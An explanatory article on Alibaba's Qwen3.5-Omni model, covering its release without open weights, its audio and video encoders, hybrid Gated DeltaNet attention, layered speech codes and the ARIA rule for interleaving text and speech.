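# Qwen3.5-Omni: Alibaba's omnimodal model of March 2026, released without open weights

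## What Alibaba released, and what "omnimodal" means

Qwen3.5-Omni is an AI model that takes in text, images, audio and video and answers in text or speech. Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud-computing group, released it on 30 March 2026 in three variants, from largest to smallest: Plus, Flash and Light. The company's Qwen team offered the model through the Qwen Chat app, online demos and Alibaba's cloud service. The team did not publish it for download, although it had done so with the previous generation. Alibaba also named no licence, according to The Decoder's article on the launch, *Qwen3.5-Omni learned to write code from spoken instructions and video*.

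The launch post was titled *Qwen3.5-Omni: Scaling Up, Toward Native Omni-Modal AGI* (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence). Alibaba called the model a "fully omni-modal LLM" (large language model), as Dogra reported in *Qwen3.5-Omni is here! Scaling up to a Native Omni-modal AGI* (2026). The Qwen Team's *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) gave a fuller account in April. It covers only Plus and Flash, so its scores and delay figures don't apply to Light.

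The team reported the best results so far on 215 tests and subtests of audio and audio-visual skill, with Plus ahead of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on sound and level with it on video with sound. It said the model recognizes speech in 113 languages and dialects, and it promised live conversation that users can interrupt. It also said the model can write computer code from spoken instructions and video, an ability it said had emerged without targeted training.

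### Tokens, weights and error rates

A token is the unit in which a model reads and writes, such as a word or part of a word, a patch of an image, or a slice of sound. In Qwen3.5-Omni, one audio token covers about 160 milliseconds, or 6.25 tokens per second. The context window is the maximum number of tokens the model can handle at once, here 262,144, abbreviated as "256k".

Those two numbers are consistent with the headline claim that the model accepts more than ten hours of audio. Ten hours is 36,000 seconds, or 225,000 tokens, which fits in the window and leaves some room for the question and the answer. The predecessor, Qwen3-Omni, used 12.5 tokens per second of audio, so the forty minutes that Alibaba advertised for it come to 30,000 tokens, which also fits in the 32,000-token window reported by The Decoder. The increase from forty minutes to ten hours therefore comes from a window eight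 times as large and half as many tokens per second of audio. Video takes far more tokens than audio. At one frame per second, Qwen3.5-Omni's window holds about 400 seconds of 720p video, less than seven minutes.

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and anyone who has them can run, study and alter the model. They are stored as a large file. When Alibaba published Qwen3-Omni, the software developer Simon Willison noted that the main version took up 70.5 gigabytes, small enough for an expensive home computer. A model has open weights if a company publishes that file under a stated licence, whether or not it also publishes the training data. The technical report gives Qwen3.5-Omni's size as "hundreds of billions" of parameters, another word for weights, without an exact count for either variant.

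Without the weights, customers use the model through an API, or application programming interface. Their program sends a recording or a clip to Alibaba's servers, which run the model and send back text or sound. Alibaba can change an API-only model while customers are using it, which it can't do to a downloaded copy. In *Service Upgrade*, a notice to customers of the earlier Qwen3-Omni-Flash, Alibaba Cloud announced that the name "qwen3-omni-flash" would soon point to a December 2025 version instead of the September one. Customers who preferred the September version had until 5 January 2026 to switch to it manually.

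Most of the claims about quality rest on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or recordings with a scoring rule. They let researchers compare models on the same material. The usual score for speech is the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words as a percentage of the words in the correct transcript. For example, if the correct transcript is "the train to Hangzhou leaves at nine from platform two" and a program returns "the train to Hangzhou now leaves at five from platform", the program has added "now", replaced "nine" with "five" and dropped "two". That is three errors in ten words, a word error rate of 30%.

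The measure treats all errors equally, so the harmless "now" counts as much as the wrong hour. It can exceed 100%, because a program can add any number of words. Researchers also apply it to synthetic speech by running the audio through a speech recogniser and comparing the result with the script. In one such test in the technical report, a voice from the company ElevenLabs scored 114.8% in Thai. For languages such as Chinese, testers often count characters instead of words.

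### One model or a chain of programs

An omnimodal model is a single model that takes in text, images, audio and video and produces text and speech. Qwen3.5-Omni does not generate images or video, so it does not meet the Qwen team's description of systems that "jointly process and generate across all modalities".

Many language models accept images without being omnimodal. Alibaba's own Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, released in February 2026, takes in text, images and video and returns text. It has no audio input, so it cannot process a video's soundtrack, and it cannot produce speech. To hold a spoken conversation with such a model, a developer has to add a speech recogniser that turns the user's voice into text and a speech synthesiser that reads the answer aloud.

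A user might film a washing machine that rattles whenever the drum speeds up, and ask in a worried voice, "Is it supposed to do that?" In the chain, the recogniser transcribes the question but loses the rattle and the worried tone, because it outputs only the words spoken. Another program picks still frames from the clip. The language model receives the question and some pictures of a washing machine, with nothing to show what "that" refers to, so it may guess that the machine is leaking. The synthesiser then reads the guess aloud in a preset tone, because only the recogniser received the user's voice.

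Qwen3.5-Omni keeps more of this. One component encodes the whole soundtrack, including both the voice and the rattle, and another encodes the frames. The model interleaves the two streams and inserts time stamps in seconds, so the noise and the speeding drum appear side by side in its input. It can then use the rattle in its diagnosis, though the diagnosis may still be wrong. A part that Alibaba calls the Thinker processes this input and writes the answer as text. A second part, the Talker, turns the text into speech, using information about the sound and pictures as well as the words. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025) explains that text tokens fully carry an answer's wording, but a spoken translation needs information from the original sound to keep the speaker's rhythm and timbre.

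Engineers can patch a chain by adding a program that labels background noises, another that labels emotions, and time stamps that tie the labels to the frames, but each addition passes on only the categories its designer thought of. One advantage of a chain is that a developer can replace one part without changing the others. Another is that the developer can read and filter the text that passes between parts. The Qwen team kept some of this second advantage, because the Thinker still writes ordinary text before the Talker speaks. The Qwen3-Omni report points out that a safety filter or a search tool can intervene between the two.

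Measured comparisons of the two designs are scarce. The business site i-SCOOP argues that Qwen3.5-Omni analyses a clip far faster than a pipeline that must transcribe, inspect frames and read subtitles separately, and that pipelines break on noisy audio and dim video. Its evidence is "public examples", meaning demonstrations, which are usually chosen because they work.

Alibaba's own documents show that an omnimodal model can answer less well when a question is spoken than when it is typed. In Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3-Omni-Flash-2025-12-01*, a post about an update to the previous model, the team claimed to have resolved an "intelligence drop" that occurred when users spoke casually. But partway through training the next generation, Qwen3.5-Omni, the team still found a "substantial gap" between answers to spoken and typed questions, and added a training stage to narrow it. A chain avoids this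 weakness because its language model always works from text, though its speech recogniser can make mistakes.

Adding audio may also slightly weaken the model's other abilities. The technical report compares Plus with Qwen3.5-Plus-Instruct, a related model without audio, on 14 text benchmarks. Plus scores lower on 12 of them, ties on one and leads on one. Most of the deficits are under three points, and the largest is five, on a test of reasoning over long documents. The team calls the two models "on par", which is fair for most purposes, but Plus trails too consistently for the differences to look like noise.

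### Where the delay builds up

In a simple chain, the recogniser waits for the end of the question, the language model waits for the transcript, and the synthesiser waits for enough text to settle the intonation of a phrase, and these delays add up for the user. Delays still add up in a single model, as the Qwen team's breakdown for Qwen3-Omni shows. The figures below are the milliseconds between the end of the input and the first sound of the answer, with one conversation running.

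| Step in Qwen3-Omni | Audio question | Video question |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing and encoding the last piece of input | 72 | 160 |
| Thinker's first text token | 88 | 160 |
| Talker's first speech token | 57 | 210 |
| Filling in the acoustic detail | 14 | 14 |
| Turning the result into a sound wave | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 234 | 547 |

The gain comes from overlapping the stages. The encoders process the input in pieces as it arrives, and once the Thinker has processed a piece, the Talker starts on it while the Thinker moves to the next. When the question ends, only the last piece remains to be processed. The model also produces speech in small units, so it can play the first 80 milliseconds before it has composed the rest of the sentence. A well-built chain can use some of these techniques too, so the difference is one of degree.

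The team calls these figures theoretical, and they leave out the time a request spends on the internet. They also grow with traffic. When the same equipment handles six conversations at once, the audio total rises from 234 to 1,172 milliseconds. More than half of that is the wait for the Thinker's first token, which rises from 88 to 673 milliseconds. The team says this delay stays "largely unaffected" by heavy use, which seems inconsistent with its own figures.

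### The Qwen-Omni line

Alibaba released the first model of the line, Qwen2.5-Omni, in March 2025. It introduced the division into Thinker and Talker that every later version has kept. Qwen3-Omni followed in September 2025, with 30 billion parameters, of which about 3 billion are active for each token. Alibaba published its weights under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. The team claimed that this single model could match specialised models of the same size in text, image, audio and video.

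Alibaba released Qwen3-Omni in September 2025, though some press accounts, including The Decoder's, incorrectly date it to April. The technical report dates from September, Willison wrote about the release that month on the day it happened, and the first version on Alibaba's cloud service has the date 15 September 2025 in its name.

The December 2025 update, Qwen3-Omni-Flash-2025-12-01, belonged to the same generation. Alibaba reported smoother speech and gains of 9.3 points on a programming benchmark and 3.2 points on VoiceBench, a test of spoken dialogue. The number of supported languages had not changed since September: 119 for text, 19 for speech recognition and 10 for speech output.

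Qwen3.5-Omni builds on Qwen3.5, a separate branch of the Qwen family. Alibaba launched the Qwen3.5 series in February 2026 with two models that take in text and images, one with open weights and one proprietary, according to Willison's *Qwen3.5* (2026). The open one was the 397-billion-parameter model that cannot process sound. Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3.5* describes its design, which activates only 17 billion parameters at a time and replaces part of the usual mechanism for relating tokens to one another with one that needs less computation, which matters for inputs as long as a ten-hour recording.

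The Qwen team took Qwen3.5-Omni's language model and image encoder from this series, added an audio encoder that it had trained separately, and then trained all the parts together on text, pictures and sound. The word "native" in the launch post's title fits this joint training, but the team began with a finished model that had never processed audio.

On 18 September 2026 Alibaba released a newer model, Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash, which has a context window of a million tokens, according to TechNode's *Alibaba’s Qwen releases Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash with 1M-token context* (2026). A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *阿里发布Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash* (2026), puts its average score over 30 tests more than 26% above that of Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus. Alibaba Cloud's current guide for developers, *Qwen-Omni*, uses the newer model in its example for written analysis but still uses Qwen3.5-Omni in its example for speech.

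## How the model takes in sound, images and video

The Thinker is a large language model that processes a single sequence of vectors, which are lists of numbers of a fixed length. Text, sound and images must all be converted into such vectors first. For text, a tokenizer splits the input into pieces from a fixed vocabulary, and the Thinker looks up one vector for each piece. The Qwen team enlarged this vocabulary from 150,000 to 250,000 entries for the Qwen3.5 generation, which it says makes encoding and decoding 10 to 60% more efficient in most languages. Sound and images first pass through separate neural networks called encoders, which the *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* describes.

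### From sound wave to audio tokens

Suppose the clip of the rattling washing machine lasts ten seconds. The software first resamples the soundtrack to 16 kHz, or 16,000 measurements of the sound wave per second. A recording at that rate cannot represent frequencies above 8 kHz, so speech remains clear but a cymbal crash loses its highest frequencies.

Next the software computes a spectrogram, a chart of how much energy the sound has at each pitch over time. It measures the energy in 128 bands of pitch over a 25-millisecond window, moves the window forward by 10 milliseconds and measures again. Neighbouring windows overlap by 15 milliseconds, so any click shorter than that falls wholly inside at least one. The bands follow the mel scale, which, like human hearing, is finer at low pitches than at high ones. The ten seconds of sound form a grid of about 1,000 columns and 128 rows.

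The audio encoder, AuT (Audio Transformer), uses four convolutional blocks to shrink the grid by a factor of 16 along the time axis. The blocks slide small filters across the grid and merge neighbouring values. This turns the 100 columns per second into 6.25 positions, each covering 160 milliseconds, somewhat less than a typical syllable. Further layers then combine each position with information from the positions around it. The ten-second soundtrack becomes about 62 audio tokens. Each is a vector that can reflect a vowel, the speaker's tone and the rattle behind the voice all at once, and unlike a text token, it does not come from a fixed vocabulary.

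The team trained AuT from scratch as the front half of a speech-to-text system, in which the encoder compresses the sound and a decoder writes out the text. The training transcripts came from Qwen3-ASR, Alibaba's speech recogniser. Because transcripts record only words, much of the model's skill with other sounds probably comes from later training, when the team adjusted the encoder together with the language model. During AuT's training, the team also varied how much surrounding audio each position could draw on. They wanted one encoder that performs well both in live conversation, where it has only the latest pieces of sound, and on uploaded recordings, where it can use a longer stretch.

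### Images and video frames

The team took the vision encoder from Qwen3.5. It uses SigLIP2, Google's design for networks that learn to match images with their captions. The previous model's encoder had about 543 million parameters, according to the *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report*. The team has not given a size for the current one.

Alibaba Cloud counts one token for each square of 32 by 32 pixels, according to its developer documentation. A 720p picture (1,280 by 720 pixels) at full size therefore takes about 900 tokens, the same number as 144 seconds of sound.

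A video is a series of such pictures, which the software samples at a rate that varies with the clip. The documentation's token calculator counts one set of tokens for every two frames. Alibaba's earlier vision model Qwen2.5-VL worked in the same way. Its encoder merges every two consecutive frames while cutting them into patches, according to *TimeLens* (2025), a study of how models locate events in video. Pairing halves the number of tokens, but a small movement between two paired frames ends up inside the same tokens.

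### Keeping sound and picture in step

To connect the rattle with the speeding drum, the Thinker must match sounds with the frames they belong to. Attention, the mechanism that relates tokens to one another, compares their contents but by itself ignores their order, so the model also needs position numbers. Qwen models use rotary position embedding (RoPE), which rotates each token's vectors by an angle proportional to its position number. The comparison of two tokens then also depends on the difference between their angles, which reflects how far apart the tokens are.

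One running count is enough to give the position of a text token, but a patch of video has a position in the frame as well as in time. The team gives each token three numbers, for time, height and width. For text, all three are equal, so the scheme is the same as an ordinary count. In the variant for omnimodal models, TM-RoPE (time-aligned multimodal RoPE), the time number rises by one every 160 milliseconds, the length of one audio token. If the rattle starts four seconds into the clip, its audio token has the time number 25, counting from zero, and so does a video frame from the same moment.

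In the older Qwen2-VL, the time number rose by one with every frame, however far apart the frames were. Qwen2.5-VL tied the number to actual time so that the model could learn the same sense of tempo from videos with different frame rates (*Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report*, 2025). Qwen2.5-Omni split sound and picture into fixed two-second chunks as well as using time numbers. Qwen3-Omni relied on the time numbers alone.

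The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) described two problems with clock-based numbers, nine months after the team introduced them. First, the numbers become large and sparse in long videos. They reach 22,500 over an hour, and with a frame every two seconds, only one number in twelve or thirteen belongs to a frame. The team found that this weakened the model's grasp of long stretches of time. Second, the gap between neighbouring frames changes with the frame rate, from about six at one frame per second to about three at two. The model therefore has to learn from many clips spread evenly over the possible frame rates, which raises the cost of training data.

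The team responded by writing the time into the input as text. Qwen3-VL puts a marker such as "<3.0 seconds>" before each patch of video, and the language model reads it like any other text. Qwen3.5-Omni uses the same kind of marker for video and also inserts timestamps into audio at random intervals, so that long recordings without pictures have them too. The markers take up some of the context window, but they use few tokens compared with the hundreds in a picture.

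The Qwen3.5-Omni paper is not entirely clear about whether the model keeps the old scheme. It criticises time numbers tied to the clock, but a paragraph later describes time numbers "explicitly anchored to absolute time" as part of the new model. The model most likely uses both written timestamps, which give the elapsed time in the clip, and position numbers, which match sound to picture at a resolution of 160 milliseconds. The paper does not explain how the model then avoids sparse numbers in long videos.

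Independent evidence supports using written timestamps. *Know-Show* (2025), a benchmark for reasoning about video, found that most models it tested, including Qwen2.5-VL, reached less than half of human performance at placing events in absolute time. Position numbers worked reasonably well for questions about the order of events, but not for questions about when they happened. Adding timestamp tokens improved temporal alignment without retraining. These results come from earlier models, so they don't measure how well Qwen3.5-Omni uses timestamps.

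### Mixture of experts

The tokens then pass through the Thinker's layers. Each layer has one part that relates the tokens to one another and another that processes each token separately. The team made both parts more efficient.

In its second part, the layer uses a mixture of experts, which has many small networks, called "experts", instead of one large one. A router scores the experts for each token and sends the token only to those with the highest scores. The experts specialise during training, without engineers assigning them subjects, and their specialisms are often hard to interpret.

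The open-weight model Qwen3.5-397B-A17B gives an idea of the proportions. Its model card, Hugging Face's *Qwen3.5 397B A17B*, lists 60 layers with 512 experts each. A token goes through ten experts that the router picks and one that all tokens share, so the model uses 17 billion of its 397 billion parameters, or about 4%, for any one token. This saves computation but not memory, because the next token may need any of the other experts. Willison put the download at 807 gigabytes.

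Alibaba has not published Qwen3.5-Omni's exact parameter count, the number of parameters active per token, or the number of layers or experts. Plus probably has close to 400 billion parameters, but Alibaba has not confirmed this. The team started the Thinker's training from the parameters of a Qwen3.5 model, which normally requires the same arrangement of layers. It also compares Plus with Qwen3.5-Plus and describes the Qwen models in its comparisons as "same-size". Qwen researcher Junyang Lin, quoted by Willison, called the hosted Qwen3.5-Plus an API version of the 397-billion-parameter model. About Flash's size, the team says only that it differs substantially from that of Plus.

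### Why long inputs are expensive

Attention works somewhat like a search. The model computes a query, a key and a value for every token, each of them a vector. To process a new token, it compares the token's query with the keys of all the tokens so far, turns the results into weights, and takes the weighted sum of the values. All the keys and values stay in memory, in the key-value cache, so the model can retrieve a detail from hours earlier exactly.

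The computation needed to compare tokens grows with the square of the input's length. An input of 32,768 tokens, the context window of Qwen3-Omni, contains about 540 million pairs of tokens to compare. An input of 262,144 tokens is eight times as long but contains 64 times as many pairs, about 34 billion. The cache grows only in proportion to the length, but the hardware has to read through it again for each new token of the answer.

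Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.5-Omni replace most of the attention layers with a cheaper kind, Gated DeltaNet, which Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh (2024), in *Gated Delta Networks*, proposed. Such a layer keeps no list of past tokens. It keeps a matrix S of fixed size and updates it with every token:

Sₜ = αₜSₜ₋₁(I − βₜkₜkₜᵀ) + βₜvₜkₜᵀ

Here k and v are the token's key and value, I is the identity matrix, and α and β are numbers between 0 and 1 that the layer computes from the token. To read from the matrix, the layer multiplies it by the token's query. The rule is easier to follow after some rearranging:

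Sₜ = αₜSₜ₋₁ + βₜ(vₜ − αₜSₜ₋₁kₜ)kₜᵀ

First, α shrinks every entry in the matrix a little. For the new key, the shrunken matrix returns αₜSₜ₋₁kₜ, and the bracket is the difference between the new value and this returned value. The layer then writes a fraction β of that difference back under the same key.

Suppose the matrix returns 10 for some key of length one, and a token arrives with the same key and the value 4. The simplest form of linear attention, an older method with a fixed-size matrix, adds the new value to the old one, so the key returns 14, which matches neither. With α and β both close to 1, Gated DeltaNet replaces the old value, and the key returns about 4. If only β is lowered, to 0.5, the key returns about 7. If α is also lowered, to 0.9, the old value first shrinks to 9 and the result is 6.5. An α close to 0 wipes the whole matrix, which is useful when a recording moves on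 to a new subject. Gated DeltaNet combines the rules of Mamba2, which could only shrink everything at once, and DeltaNet, which could only correct one key at a time.

The layer does the same arithmetic for each token at the start of a recording and ten hours in, but its recall is not exact. If each key has 128 numbers, the matrix can hold at most 128 mutually perpendicular keys. Beyond that, the stored values start to interfere with one another, which Yang and colleagues call "memory collisions". They hid a number in a long text and tested whether models of 1.3 billion parameters could find it. Gated DeltaNet succeeded 92.2% of the time in texts of about 4,000 tokens but only 29.6% of the time at 8,000. Mamba2 did worse, at 56.2% and 17.0%. When the hidden item was a long random identifier, Gated DeltaNet's score fell from 84.2% at 2,000 tokens to 27.6% at 4,000. Larger models can store more,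 but a recording of 225,000 tokens is also far longer than these texts.

### Three cheap layers to one exact layer

Because of this weakness, the Qwen team kept some ordinary attention, and it calls the combination hybrid attention. The 60 layers of Qwen3.5-397B-A17B form 15 groups, each with three Gated DeltaNet layers followed by one attention layer. The model card's dimensions are enough to work out how many numbers each kind of layer has to store:

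| Input length | Same length in audio | One attention layer | One Gated DeltaNet layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 tokens | 2 min 44 s | 1.05 million | 1.05 million |
| 32,768 tokens | 1 h 27 min | 33.6 million | 1.05 million |
| 262,144 tokens | 11 h 39 min | 268 million | 1.05 million |

For inputs under three minutes, Gated DeltaNet saves no memory compared with attention. At the full window, an attention layer stores 256 times as much as a Gated DeltaNet layer. For a single conversation of that length, the model's 15 attention layers store about 4 billion numbers, or 8 gigabytes at two bytes each. If all 60 layers used attention, they would need 32 gigabytes. These figures are based on Qwen3.5's dimensions and apply to Omni-Plus only if it has the same layers.

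The ratio of three Gated DeltaNet layers to one attention layer is a compromise. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), an account of training Qwen3.5 further with reinforcement learning, equal numbers waste memory on the cache, seven to one loses recall, and three teams independently arrived at three to one. The same account reports that perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rises about 82-fold without the attention layers and more than 35,000-fold without the Gated DeltaNet layers. The Gated DeltaNet layers clearly do more than save memory, but this doesn't prove that one of them matters more than one attention layer, since there are three times as many of them.

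The design has disadvantages for engineers. *What Broke & Why* describes a training crash in the specialised code that Gated DeltaNet requires. Some engineers save memory by discarding unimportant tokens from the cache, but this works only in the attention layers. *TokenGate* (2026), which applies such a method to a small Qwen3.5 model, points out that a Gated DeltaNet matrix blends all past tokens, so individual tokens can't be removed from it.

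Alibaba Cloud reported that Qwen3.5-397B-A17B generates text 3.5 times as fast as the older Qwen3-235B-A22B with 32,000 tokens of context, and 7.2 times as fast with 256,000. The older model activates 22 billion parameters per token instead of 17 billion, which explains only a small part of the difference. The gap widens as the context grows, as one would expect from hybrid attention. The team claims a similar benefit for Qwen3.5-Omni on long audio and video but does not compare it with a version that uses attention throughout.

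### What fits in the window

A ten-hour recording takes up 225,000 of the context window's 262,144 tokens, which leaves 37,144 for the question, the timestamps and the answer. Alibaba's cloud service counts audio at a slightly higher rate, 7 tokens per second, and Alibaba Cloud's documentation of 31 March 2026 shows that it already did at launch. At that rate, ten hours come to 252,000 tokens and leave only 10,144. The company does not explain the difference, which may be due to the inserted timestamps or to rounding. Customers cannot test the ten-hour limit in one request, because the API accepts at most three hours of audio.

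The limit for video is 400 seconds of 720p at one frame per second. That much fits in the 262,144-token window only because the encoder merges frames in pairs. A 720p picture takes 900 tokens, so 400 unmerged frames would need 360,000. Merging reduces this to 180,000, or 450 per frame, and the soundtrack adds 2,500. Even after merging, a second of video without its soundtrack takes 72 times as many tokens as a second of sound.

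At 450 tokens per frame, however, the window could hold about 575 seconds of video with sound. The advertised limit may be lower because the token calculator caps the visual part of a video at 180,224 tokens, almost exactly what 400 frames need at full 720p. That would leave about 82,000 tokens for sound, text and the answer. Alibaba has not said that the limit comes from this cap, and the calculator shrinks frames below full 720p. It allows each pair at most 640 tokens, so 400 frames take no more than 128,000 by its count.

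The model can take longer videos at lower quality. The calculator selects at most 2,048 frames and shrinks them further until the video fits under the cap of 180,224 tokens. An hour of video gets one frame every 1.76 seconds and 176 tokens for each pair of frames, equivalent to a picture of about 566 by 318 pixels. Small print that is legible at 720p may be unreadable at that size, and a one-second event can fall between two frames.

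## How the model produces speech

The Talker starts producing speech while the Thinker is still generating text. If the Thinker answers the question about the washing machine with "No, stop the cycle and check the drum," the Talker receives these words as text tokens, a few at a time. It also receives the text of the earlier conversation and the Thinker's internal representations of the sound and pictures, so the user's worried voice can influence how the reply sounds. According to the *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report*, the Talker uses this context to adjust rhythm, intonation, loudness and emotion. Its own system prompt describes the voice it should use.

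Like the Thinker, the Talker is a mixture of experts with hybrid attention, but it produces speech tokens. In Qwen2.5-Omni, the Talker also received the Thinker's internal representations of its text. The Qwen team dropped these in Qwen3-Omni, which made the two parts easier to control separately. The *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* explains that a developer can use one system prompt for the style of the answer and another for the voice.

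### Coding sound in layers

A language model picks each token from a finite list, but a sound wave varies continuously. An audio codec converts between tokens and sound. Its encoder cuts the sound into short frames and describes each with numbers from a list, and its decoder turns the numbers back into sound. For Qwen3.5-Omni, the team built an encoder called Qwen3.5-Omni-Audio-Tokenizer, which uses residual vector quantisation (RVQ).

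In RVQ, the encoder computes a vector for the frame, finds the closest match in a codebook, a learned list of vectors, and records that entry's number. Since the match is rarely exact, the encoder subtracts the entry from the vector and looks up what is left, the residual, in another codebook. It repeats this for each layer.

To illustrate with a single number, suppose the encoder has to store 37.4. The nearest entry in a codebook of tens is 40, which leaves a remainder of −2.6. The nearest entry in a codebook of whole numbers is −3, which leaves 0.4, and a codebook of tenths contains exactly 0.4. Adding 40, −3 and 0.4 restores the original number. The early layers store a rough approximation and the later ones add detail.

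Alibaba has not published how many codebooks Qwen3.5-Omni uses for speech, but the team says the model adopted Qwen3-Omni's speech representation. *Reproducing the Speech Labels of Qwen3-Omni's Talker* (Chen, 2026) describes how that model uses 16 codebooks for each frame, each with 2,048 entries. The codebooks hold 32,768 entries altogether, which can be combined to describe 2,048¹⁶ different frames. Each entry number takes 11 bits, so at 12.5 frames per second, a second of speech takes 2,200 bits, about 1/175 as many as an uncompressed 16-bit recording at the same 24 kHz.

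A speech frame almost certainly lasts 80 milliseconds in Qwen3.5-Omni, as it does in Qwen3-Omni. The Flash variant's Talker computes a frame in 14.2 milliseconds, and the team reports that computing a frame takes 0.178 times as long as playing it, which implies a frame of about 80 milliseconds. That is half the length of the 160-millisecond audio tokens the model uses for listening.

The later layers depend heavily on the earlier ones, because a different choice in one layer changes the residual for every later layer. Chen encoded the same recordings twice, on different graphics chips and with different batch sizes. The resulting tiny rounding differences changed 1% of the entries in the first layer but 24% across all 16 layers. Qwen3-Omni's Talker did not favor the codes from either chip, which suggests that many different codes can represent nearly the same sound.

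Alibaba released Qwen3-Omni's Talker without the encoder that had produced its training data. Chen compared the Talker's tables with public codecs and found that they match the first 16 codebooks of Mimi, a codec from the research lab Kyutai, layer by layer. A codec with the same architecture as Mimi but different weights did not match at all. Outsiders can't run this check on Qwen3.5-Omni without its weights, so they can't tell whether its tokenizer also uses Mimi's codebooks.

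### From codes to sound

Two networks predict each frame. The Talker's main network takes in the combined codes of the latest frame and predicts the first-layer entry of the next one. A small multi-token prediction (MTP) module then predicts the entries for the remaining layers. All these tokens belong to the same 80-millisecond frame, whereas multi-token prediction in text models usually means predicting several upcoming words.

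The figures for Qwen3-Omni show why the team divided the work. Each second of speech contains 200 codes, from 16 layers at 12.5 frames per second. The main network has 3 billion parameters, of which 300 million are active, and generated about 140 tokens per second in the team's test. If it had to predict every layer, it could not generate speech in real time. With the MTP module, it takes only 12.5 steps per second of speech, and the module predicts the other 187.5 codes with 80 million parameters. Alibaba has not published the sizes of these parts for Qwen3.5-Omni.

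A decoder called Code2Wav turns the codes into a sound wave. It is a causal convolutional network, whose filters cover only the current frame and earlier ones, so it can output each frame's 80 milliseconds of sound as soon as that frame's codes are complete. Qwen2.5-Omni used a slower decoder that had to wait for a whole block of tokens. However, a causal decoder can't use later frames to smooth a transition.

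*Qwen3.8-Omni* (2026), the paper on Alibaba's newer model, describes the same layered codes and MTP module, but with a decoder that outputs sound sampled at 48 kHz instead of 24 kHz. This doubles the highest frequency it can reproduce, from 12 to 24 kHz.

### Text and speech at different rates

The Talker has to speak text that is still arriving, and the ratio of speech frames to text tokens varies. At 150 words per minute, an English word lasts 400 milliseconds on average, or five frames, but "a" may take one frame and "refrigerator" ten. The ratio is also lower for languages whose words the tokenizer splits into many small pieces. *X2Streaming-TTS* (2026), which presents a method for speaking text as it arrives, calls the number of speech steps per text token the expansion ratio and describes it as typically well above one.

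The Qwen team blames this mismatch for skipped words, wrong pronunciations and ambiguous numbers in streamed speech. The team doesn't explain the mechanism, but there are two likely causes. If the speech gets ahead of the text, the Talker has to pronounce text it hasn't received yet. For example, if the number 1,250 arrives one digit at a time, the right start after the "1" could be "one thousand", "twelve hundred" or just "one". If the text gets far ahead of the speech, the Talker has to keep track of which words it has already spoken, and it may lose its place.

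Qwen3-Omni's Talker received text and speech on two parallel tracks, a design in which each step of the network can take in a token from each. If it takes one text token per frame, a sentence with 4 text tokens and 12 frames runs out of text after 4 frames. For the other 8, the Talker has to infer from context which word comes next.

Other systems interleave text and speech in a single sequence. The simplest scheme is a fixed pattern of n text tokens followed by m speech frames, which *Uni-Stream* (2026) compares with other schemes. The *dots.tts Technical Report* (2026) describes a system that alternates one text token with one 160-millisecond step of audio until the text runs out, then produces only audio. It can start speaking after a single text token, but it uses the same pattern for fast and slow speakers and for every language. *MiniCPM-o 4.5* (2026) criticises fixed ratios because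 the speech can fall behind a changing situation. Its model adjusts the amount of text in each chunk to match how long the text takes to say.

Another approach aligns text and speech exactly. A program such as the Montreal Forced Aligner (MFA) finds when each word occurs in a training recording, so developers can place the word's text next to its sound. *CTC-TTS* (2026) lists several systems that work like this. The aligner needs a pronunciation dictionary and an acoustic model for each language, which is a burden for a model meant to speak 36 languages and dialects. The Qwen team wanted to avoid both forced alignment and fixed ratios.

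### ARIA's rule

The team's solution is Adaptive Rate Interleave Alignment, or ARIA. It places text and speech tokens in one stream under a single rule: in every prefix of the stream, the ratio of speech tokens to text tokens may not exceed the ratio for the whole item. A prefix is any stretch that starts at the beginning. If a prefix contains s speech tokens and t text tokens, and the whole item contains S and T, the rule is

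s/t ≤ S/T, or equivalently s/S ≤ t/T.

The second form means that the share of the speech the Talker has produced may never exceed the share of the text it has received. When a quarter of the text has arrived, for example, the Talker may have produced at most a quarter of the speech. The stream must also begin with text, because no speech is allowed while t is zero.

For example, the sentence "The train is late" might have 4 text tokens and 12 speech tokens, counting each frame as one token. The speech would last 0.96 seconds, and the ratio of speech tokens to text tokens for the whole item would be 3. In the table, T is a text token and S is a speech token. The ratio rises only when speech is added, so it only needs to be checked at the end of each run of speech.

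| Order | Ratio after each run of speech | Permitted? |
|---|---|---|
| T SSS T SSS T SSS T SSS | 3, 3, 3, 3 | Yes |
| TT SSSS T SSSS T SSSS | 2, 2.67, 3 | Yes |
| T SSSS T SS T SSS T SSS | 4, 3, 3, 3 | No |

The last order also ends with a ratio of 3, but it breaks the rule because its first five tokens contain four speech tokens and only one text token.

The rule permits 140 of the 1,820 possible orders of 4 text tokens and 12 speech tokens. One permitted order puts all the text first, as a system that doesn't stream would. The Qwen team does not say which permitted order the model uses.

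The choice matters because ARIA limits only the overall ratio and does not match individual words to their sounds. Suppose the four words take 1, 5, 2 and 4 frames. In the first order in the table, the Talker produces three frames after receiving "The". The last two belong to "train", so the Talker would have to predict them before receiving that word's text. In the second order, every word's text comes before its sound. ARIA's rule permits both orders.

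ARIA can also force the Talker to wait. If the first word took five frames, the rule would prevent the Talker from finishing it before receiving the second word. This gives the Talker some information about what follows, which helps with intonation and numbers, but the benefit depends on where the long words fall.

### How the Talker could know the ratio

During training, the ratio is easy to calculate because the recording and its transcript are both complete. In a live conversation, neither total is known because the Thinker and the Talker have not finished the text and speech. The team writes that ARIA "enforces" the limit on every prefix of "the generated sequence", but does not explain where the ratio comes from during generation or define an "item", which could be a sentence or a whole answer.

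Most likely, the team used the rule to arrange the training data, and the Talker learned from these examples when to speak and when to take in more text. *Uni-Stream* does something similar in its aligned version. Word timings determine where each stretch of speech ends in the training data, and the model predicts these boundaries itself in use. If Qwen3.5-Omni works like this, its live speech will usually follow the rule but isn't guaranteed to.

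The system could also estimate the ratio in advance. *CaDiS* (2026) describes a speech generator that measures how fast a person speaks in a sample recording, then uses that speed and the text of a new sentence to predict how long the sentence will take to say. But the generator needs the whole sentence before it can start, so the same method would delay Qwen3.5-Omni's first words.

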